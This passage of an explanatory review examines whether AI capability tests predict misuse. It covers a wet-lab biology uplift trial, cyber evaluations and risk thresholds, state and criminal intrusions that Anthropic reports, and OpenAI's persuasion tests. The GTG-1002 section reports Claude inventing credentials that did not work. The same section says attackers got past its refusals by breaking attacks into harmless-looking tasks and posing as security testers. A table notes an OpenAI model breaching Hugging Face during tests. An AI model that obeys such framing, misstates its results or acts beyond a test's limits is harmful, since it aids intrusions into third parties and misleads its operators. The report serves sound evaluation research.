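The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

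| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues rank the virologists last, and the virologists were certainly far too optimistic about beginners. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, close to the later estimate of 1.32 times the rate without AI, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than how much AI would help them. There were so few virologists that this may be chance.

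The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

It makes sense that the forecasters' estimates moved so little. The trial provided evidence about only one step between a model and an outbreak, and it didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack. The forecasters' initial estimates of the risk also varied widely, with a quarter of them at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more.

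The researchers then asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. If 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecaster would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent, roughly double the earlier figure. If half of the participants completed the core tasks, the estimate would rise to 1.3 per cent. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to produce a much smaller increase in the chance of an outbreak.

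After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on benchmarks.

### Wrong answers from the models

The participants' conversations with the models are the most direct evidence of why AI helped so little in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

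These errors were a particular problem when assembling DNA, the only task on which the AI group did worse. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the right ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the records with other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation. They looked at one step in that task, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. Participants could do this step entirely on a computer, so poor manual skill could not explain a failure.

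The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Since only 12 people succeeded, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some of those were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what each had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right pieces, and four of those had used the wrong method, which left 29 people whose attempt could have worked.

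Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent. The original count would have given 12 out of 56, or 21 per cent. Hands-on skill was therefore a smaller obstacle in this task than it had first seemed. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes, twice as many as there were. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory.

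Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and give much better answers to badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. That trial would still have to show that people with better advice complete the work, because the corrected mistakes occurred at only some of the steps.

The finding also shows a weakness in the question sets. Active Site had chosen its models for their high scores on three benchmarks, including the VCT and a set of questions about cloning, the technique used in the DNA task. Yet the models gave beginners bad advice on cloning. Benchmark questions are complete and written by experts, whereas these participants had to work out what to ask and which information to include.

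### Users who ask too little

How people used AI probably mattered too. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert can discard a bad suggestion and use a good one, so a benchmark written by experts may overstate how much the same model can help a novice.

Participants in the laboratory also varied greatly in how much they used the models, and some hardly used them at all. But those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging people to use it more might not have helped. They may have needed to use it differently. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

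In the computer-based trial, Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is unsurprising when the model is more likely than the user to be right and only the answer counts. In the laboratory, the same deference could lead a novice to spend a week on an experiment that had no chance of working.

The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, those with AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time, and those without it about 35 per cent. AI therefore made people's confidence a slightly better guide to their accuracy, but not good enough for them to catch most mistakes.

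A model may also become more useful after a trial ends. Righetti notes in his METR post that other companies may take months to build tools that make the model easier to use. He says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

### Skills that are hard to write down

The third possible explanation is that a chatbot may be unable to teach hands-on skills. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show someone how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in writing. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them.

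Researchers disagree about how much the need for such tacit knowledge protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar experimental failures takes years of experience. They argue that misuse would not always require the harder skills, so security experts should not rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

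The trial offers some support for this view. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. Five people without AI completed all three core tasks. But for each of the other two core tasks, more than four-fifths of the participants had not succeeded after eight weeks. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, base their estimates mainly on their own experience, and the students they cite as quick learners usually have teachers.

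The organisers also simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to combine the stages into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to ask other people for help, while a real attacker could take longer and get help. The trial's success rates therefore do not estimate how often a real attempt would succeed.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Bad advice clearly mattered in assembling DNA, but nobody has published a comparable count for producing a virus that shows how many failures began with bad advice and how many with bad technique. Developers need to know this because better models will remove failures that begin with bad advice but may do little about those that begin with bad technique.

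### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think that trials with complete beginners study the wrong people. SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack will be those who were already almost capable of one and needed only a little extra help. Such people could ask better questions and reject bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that even basic university training in biology may let people benefit more from AI than novices do.

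If this is right, novice trials will give a late warning. By the time a model can help a beginner complete the whole process, it may have been helping trained people for years with their particular difficulties. A developer that added safeguards only after novices succeeded would have had none during that period.

The argument for testing novices is that they could account for more successful attacks than experts, even if each novice is far less likely to succeed, because far more of them might try. Developers also have a practical reason to study people with limited training, because their lower thresholds for biological risk refer to people with a basic technical background.

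People with a biology degree but little research experience are numerous and trained. Jia and colleagues cite an official estimate that 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees were awarded in the United States in 2022. At that rate, more than 2.5 million people would gain such a degree in 20 years. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about them. Half its participants were studying biological subjects, and prior experience made no significant difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells. But the organisers had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

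Trials with experts have so far measured written plans. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, with or without a version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the difference is consistent with experts benefiting more. In a RAND study the same year, teams planned a biological attack with or without AI, and judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

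Later models helped experts more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes another planning exercise, in which average scores were about 64 per cent with AI and 37 per cent without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

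Those ratios are lower than the 3.5 for novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, but the difference does not show that novices are more dangerous. Experts score higher to begin with, so a smaller ratio can still bring them closer to a workable plan. The scores also come from different tasks and marking schemes.

The expert trials only partly support the critics. They show that recent models can improve a trained person's plans, but not that the person could then carry them out. Experts might be better than novices at turning AI advice into laboratory results, because they could correct its mistakes, but they might also gain less from it, because they already know much of it. Finding out would require a laboratory trial with experts.

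Such a trial would be harder to design, because experts differ from each other much more than beginners do. Each expert could complete two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, as the ten people answering questions did in the computer-based trial. The researchers could then measure each person's improvement without needing two evenly matched groups.

### Using a few trials to calibrate cheap tests

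SecureBio ranks the evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are the weakest, followed by evaluations of a model on a computer and then by uplift trials in the real world. Actual attacks and near misses would be the strongest evidence, although SecureBio notes that even these might be inconclusive. Investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI, and inquiries into past biological attacks took years.

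Even a method high in this ranking can give an unreliable answer. SecureBio warns that a trial with the wrong participants, tasks or length may miss a real risk, and that people may then take the result as proof of safety. It considers the Active Site trial the only one large enough so far, but even that trial had little chance of detecting a doubling.

SecureBio proposes connecting the tiers by looking for "correlates of uplift". The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists can sometimes estimate how well a vaccine protects people by measuring antibodies in their blood, without waiting to see who falls ill. They first need trials that show which antibody levels are associated with protection. Similarly, researchers could use a few uplift trials to find out which benchmark scores are associated with success in the laboratory, and then run only the benchmarks on each new model.

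The simplest approach would be to measure the uplift from several models, plot it against the models' benchmark scores, and use the pattern to predict the uplift from the next model. Researchers would need at least two models to draw a line, and more to check whether the line predicts uplift.

The Active Site trial provides only one point on such a graph. Its participants could switch between models from three companies and use several at once, so the result cannot be separated by model. Dividing the 77 people in the AI group among four models would have left about 19 users for each, far too few to measure differences between them, although Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there.

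Researchers comparing one year's trial with the next could also reliably detect only large differences. Suppose Active Site repeated its 2025 trial with newer models and estimated their effect about as precisely. To be confident that the newer models helped more, the researchers would need to find an uplift of about 3.5 at a typical task, compared with 1.42 in the first trial. If more people completed the tasks, the estimates would be more precise and a smaller difference might be enough.

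SecureBio suggests matching individual steps in a trial to benchmark tasks. This is more promising because every participant attempts many steps and leaves a record of the advice they received and what happened next. Rodriguez and colleagues have done much of this for one step, choosing pieces of DNA.

To do it for a whole trial, researchers would need:

- the full conversations between participants and models, linked to the result of each attempt
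- laboratory notebooks, because the requests for materials alone gave a misleading picture of what people did
- matching records from people without AI, to show which failures happen anyway
- benchmark questions for each step, including the vague and incomplete questions that beginners ask
- scores on those questions for the models in the trial as well as for newer ones

They would then have to test the method by predicting the result of a new trial before it began. If newer models answered the DNA questions correctly but novices who used them failed just as often, scores on those questions would correlate poorly with uplift.

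A benchmark that passed this check could also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues' participants typed questions to the AI and read its answers, and most of the help in the laboratory came the same way. A future model might watch a beginner through a camera and correct their technique, or control laboratory equipment itself. Questions chosen because they predicted the value of written advice might then underestimate the uplift, and researchers would need another trial to find out by how much.

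## Cyber tests and the intrusions that followed

Cyber tests are easier than biology tests to compare with real attacks, because spies and criminals already use AI models to break into computer systems, and Anthropic has published detailed accounts of several cases. The comparison is still rough, since Anthropic doesn't say which version of its model each attacker used.

### Puzzles, real flaws and practice networks

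The most common cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the model must break into a deliberately weakened program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The puzzles in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) cover areas such as websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). The puzzles are easy to score, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. But the model is looking for a weakness that is known to exist, and the designer has planned a route to it. OpenAI acknowledges that such puzzles test isolated skills and miss much of what a real hacking campaign requires, such as deceiving employees and adapting to an opponent.

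In a vulnerability-finding task, the model looks for flaws in real software. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 tasks based on flaws in web applications, though it could run only 34 of them. The model gets a general goal but no description of the flaw and no access to the application's code. OpenAI averages the results of three attempts instead of taking the best one, because an attacker who fails less often is less likely to be detected. The test covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws deeper in a computer's system more useful to attackers.

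A cyber range is a simulated network that the model attacks over many steps. It might have to break into one machine, find a password there and use it to reach another machine that holds the protected data. This is much closer to a real intrusion, but the networks are tidier and less well guarded than real ones. OpenAI's ranges contain few of the distracting details that build up in a real network over years of use, and they lack the monitoring that might stop an attack. One newer scenario does temporarily lock the model out if it sets off too many alarms.

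OpenAI gives a model a pass on a range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would pass about 81 per cent of the time. The standard is reasonable for attackers who can keep trying, but it overstates the danger from attackers who would lose access after one mistake.

### Choosing tests from records of attacks

Google DeepMind has proposed a different way of choosing cyber tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with records of real attacks and examines which steps AI would make cheaper.

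Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other records, the researchers selected seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws. They preferred kinds that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They divided each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to the attacker's final goal, such as stealing data.

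To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost. Weaponisation, or preparing the tools for the attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and averaged 36 per cent of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19 per cent.

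These shares limit how much an attacker can save at any one stage. If a model did all the weaponisation for free, the average attack would still cost 64 per cent as much as before. A model that halved the cost of every stage would save the attacker more, even if it did not excel at any of them.

The researchers then picked 50 unpublished challenges that matched the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model at the time, solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hardest. It did best at staying hidden, with a success rate of 40 per cent, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6 per cent. It could give only 30 commands per challenge, so a higher limit might have raised its scores.

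Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without enabling breakthroughs. They also thought existing tests focused on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and keeping access to a system after breaking in.

Their method connects tests to cost, which attackers care about. The published results, however, are mostly success rates on puzzles. They include a chart of where AI might save money, but no measured savings. The cost estimates come from ten people at one company. Tests chosen from records of past misuse could also be slow to cover a new method, because those records show what attackers tried with older models. For this reason, the researchers intend to keep updating their selection of attacks.

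### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI also draws on past attacks when choosing tests, but only the most severe ones. It found that each severe incident it studied had required three skills: finding advanced exploits (ways to take advantage of a flaw), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It links the puzzles to finding exploits, the ranges to automation, and CVE-Bench to consistency.

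A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI considers doing well on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to meet OpenAI's standard on all three tests. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles, and scored 90 per cent on CVE-Bench compared with 87. It improved most clearly on the ranges, where it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and the older model passed eight.

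OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for a "High" rating. If it based this on CVE-Bench, it relied on a difference of only about three successful runs out of 102 between that model and the newer one. The range results are a stronger reason for treating the newer model differently.

OpenAI called the decision a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already begun planning as though each new model could reach the threshold, so the decision was not a sudden reaction to the scores.

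In an outside test, the security company Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex less capable of long attacks than OpenAI had. The model solved 86 per cent of Irregular's short network tasks and 53 per cent of its evasion tasks, but completed none of its longer scenarios, whereas it passed most of OpenAI's. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* explains that the model often made a promising start but could not keep its reasoning coherent across several stages or adapt when an assumption proved wrong. A model's score on one cyber range is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another network.

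OpenAI had stronger evidence for its first "Critical" rating. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that it had.

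Meanwhile, security experts had tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. According to OpenAI, the model found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws to run commands on the computer, and combined the operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Unlike a puzzle score, this is direct evidence of the ability OpenAI was worried about. But the threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described only these two targets in detail. OpenAI also based its decision on private tests that outsiders cannot check.

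### When the tests became too easy

Models improved so quickly that many cyber tests soon stopped being useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that average scores on OpenAI's puzzles rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same trend. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next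 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but completing the harder range as well suggests a real improvement.

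AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had gained access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize models for setting off alarms.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their limits accurately. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

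To keep the measurements comparable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without a limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length. The limit preserves the trend, but the results understate what a determined attacker could do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

OpenAI stopped reporting results for easy school- and university-level puzzles and added four harder scenarios to its cyber ranges. This gave scores some room to rise again but made them hard to compare across system cards. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, passed 73 per cent of the 11 older scenarios but 53 per cent of the full set of 15.

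Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

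AISI plans to make its ranges harder by adding defences, including active monitoring and responses to attacks in progress. Defended ranges should show whether a model can avoid detection, which undefended ranges cannot do however many steps they have. AISI will also track how AI-run security tests perform on real systems.

Saturation also makes it harder to settle disputes about individual models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Near-maximum scores could hide a difference between the two. On The Last Ones, where neither was near the maximum, GPT-5.5 finished three times in ten attempts and the newer Mythos Preview six times, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

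### Test results and reported misuse side by side

The table lists these results alongside the main cases that developers reported. It excludes cases where models breached real systems during tests, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, because those were accidents, not misuse by people.

| Date | Test result or decision | Reported misuse |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 11 of Google DeepMind's 50 challenges | Google has records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks |
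| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on OpenAI's puzzles | Anthropic reports that a criminal used Claude Code to extort several organisations (GTG-2002) |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign GTG-1002 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% on OpenAI's puzzles | Anthropic discloses GTG-1002 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI gives its first "High" rating, to GPT-5.3-Codex | |
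| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes one AISI range in 3 of 10 attempts | A lone hacktivist uses Claude against European political parties (spring 2026) |
| May 2026 | A newer Mythos Preview finishes AISI's two ranges in 6 and 3 of 10 attempts | |
| September 2026 | OpenAI gives its first "Critical" rating, to Astra | Anthropic describes espionage, extortion and hacktivist operations that it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 |

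Scores and reported misuse both increased, but this alone does not show that the scores predicted the misuse. Most of the test results are for OpenAI's and Google's models, while most of the misuse cases involve Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have become better at finding misuse, and any two things that grow over the same 18 months will appear related.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

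The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI. Anthropic does not name the model that was running in it, so outsiders cannot look up which tests the model was given or what Anthropic wrote about cyber risk in its system card.

The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Most tasks looked harmless on their own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it had copied.

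Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The estimate's exact meaning is unclear. Anthropic based it on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. In Anthropic's example, people contributed about 4 per cent of the working time, much less than the 10 to 20 per cent it gives for the whole campaign. The larger figure may include planning, or it may measure something other than time. Neither figure seems to include the work people did to build the attack software.

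Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

Some security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, doubted Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025, apparently republished by Digitpatrox) reports that some called the account "made up" or accused Anthropic of overstating the incident. Critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. They also argued that the campaign should make little practical difference to defenders, because existing systems can probably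 detect the open-source tools it used.

The lack of technical traces is a serious objection because it leaves Anthropic as the only source for most of the story. MITRE, an American organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, now lists the campaign, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's description and adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that security teams should use more AI. But a company gains little from revealing that spies misused its product, and Anthropic disclosed in its report that the model had made false claims. Anthropic's next major threat report, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise for several cases.

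The complaint about ordinary tools is consistent with Anthropic's report, where the company stresses that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on standard open-source tools and developed little that was technically new. Anthropic sees the novelty in how much of the work a small number of people could leave to the model.

### Whether the tests foresaw it

Anthropic had expected something like this. When it announced the case, it said that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months and that it had predicted further progress, but that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used these capabilities at scale. The tests had therefore indicated the direction of change. They gave no forecast of when a campaign would happen, who would run it or how many targets it would have, so the case cannot confirm or refute them in any detail.

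Most of the tests also measured whether a model could solve difficult technical problems, but the GTG-1002 group mainly needed one that could do a lot of routine work with existing tools. A model could fail most of these tests and still be very useful for such work. Rodriguez and colleagues had come closer to anticipating this kind of use in March 2025, when they concluded that AI mainly contributed speed and scale, though they had tested a different company's model.

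Ranges resemble the campaign much more than puzzles do. But a developer usually measures how often a model succeeds against one simulated network, while the group attacked about 30 organisations. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance against each of 30 targets can expect three successful intrusions. That rate could be enough for a spy who needs to get into any one of several ministries, even though it might look reassuring in a system card.

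Capture-the-flag scores also omit a model's false claims. An invented flag earns no credit, but the score does not show how often the model invents flags or how much time a human operator would lose checking them. This omission could make a model look more useful to attackers than it is.

The campaign also depended on the attackers choosing to use Claude, and on their getting past its refusals by pretending to work for security companies. Tests of ability do not measure either of these factors.

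The GTG-1002 campaign also raises doubts about where OpenAI set its "High" threshold. It took place about five months before OpenAI treated any of its own models as possibly reaching that level. The threshold covers whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets with little human help, but people still approved the main steps in GTG-1002, and Anthropic does not say how well the victims were defended. The campaign may therefore have fallen short of "High". If so, AI can significantly help spies before it reaches the level that triggers OpenAI's stronger safeguards.

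Without knowing which model the attackers used, nobody can show that the tests gave false reassurance. The tests predicted the general trend, but most were designed to answer a different question from the one the campaign raised.

### The cases from 2026

The campaign's method spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, had begun to run largely automated attacks. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. Several can still be compared with particular kinds of test.

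GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers that included two undergraduates, did work very similar to the vulnerability-finding tests. Its AI agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, even while its members were away. One project produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a security product in its own lab. Tests on real software are therefore relevant for anticipating this kind of misuse.

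GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware. If they did, AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Evading detection was one of the abilities that Rodriguez and colleagues thought tests were neglecting. Later tests of evasion gave mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved about half of Irregular's tasks but failed the OpenAI scenario that penalised it for setting off alarms. But the group didn't need a model that could avoid detection at the first attempt, because it could keep revising its malware before using it in live operations.

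Other attackers relied on much simpler methods. Anthropic describes several operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The attackers often began with passwords or access keys that companies had accidentally exposed. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for such keys. In another operation, the attackers started with one stolen key and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

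These operations do not fit neatly into OpenAI's threat model, which separates "frontier" operations, which are sustained and often use specially made tools, from conventional abuse, such as password theft and opportunistic ransomware. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly used conventional methods, but with AI they used them against many organisations at once. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. A test built around well-defended targets would be a poor measure of how much AI helps with attacks like this, where the difficult part is sorting through huge numbers of poorly protected ones.

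GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who ran the whole campaign on stolen AI access keys. With Claude's help, they developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and used it to break into at least four websites. They also took about 140,000 records from another target, including people's political opinions.

Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because nobody knows what these people would have achieved without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and two of the Chinese group's members were studying computing. Anthropic tried to judge how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of the attacks, but it had no similar attackers without AI to compare them with. An uplift trial could provide that comparison for harmless versions of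 the same tasks.

The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so test scores did not predict which models attackers used. Anthropic attributes the lack of such activity to the stronger safeguards on Mythos, and attackers had also had less time to use the newer models. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

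Lack of interest is a less likely explanation. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed.

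## Persuasion: a risk that was tested and then dropped

When the cyber tests became too easy for models, developers built harder ones. By contrast, OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness until early 2025, then removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks that April. At the time, its models still scored below the level that would have blocked a release.

### How OpenAI tested for it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill with almost none. It therefore defined the risk levels by comparison with human persuaders.

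| Level | The model is as persuasive as | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | A typical opinion article, or a conversation with an ordinary person | A cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

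Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "High" once safeguards were in place. The company called its risk levels speculative. No experiment can include a country-wide change agent, so OpenAI had to compare its models with more ordinary people.

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could change people's opinions. The *GPT-4o System Card* compares the model's articles and chatbots with professional writers' articles on political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of 12 cases, so OpenAI rated the model's text just inside "Medium" risk. OpenAI then tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as human ones, and spoken conversations with the AI 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, both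 AI effects were close to zero, and OpenAI rated the voice "Low" risk.

It used four other tests for its next major model, which OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes:

- **ChangeMyView:** the model replied to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored its replies and those of forum members for persuasiveness. The model's reply beat a human one about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.
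- **Political messages:** people chose the more persuasive of two short social media posts by different models. A version of o1 without safeguards won 47.1 per cent of its contests with GPT-4o.
- **MakeMePay:** the model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o. It received a payment in 27 per cent of conversations but only 4 per cent of the money available.
- **MakeMeSay:** the model tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, and did roughly 20 per cent better than GPT-4o did in the same role.

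OpenAI rated o1 "Medium" because the model wrote about as persuasively as people but did not outperform the best human writers. OpenAI would have considered a score above 95 per cent on the Reddit test clearly superhuman, and o1 scored not far below that.

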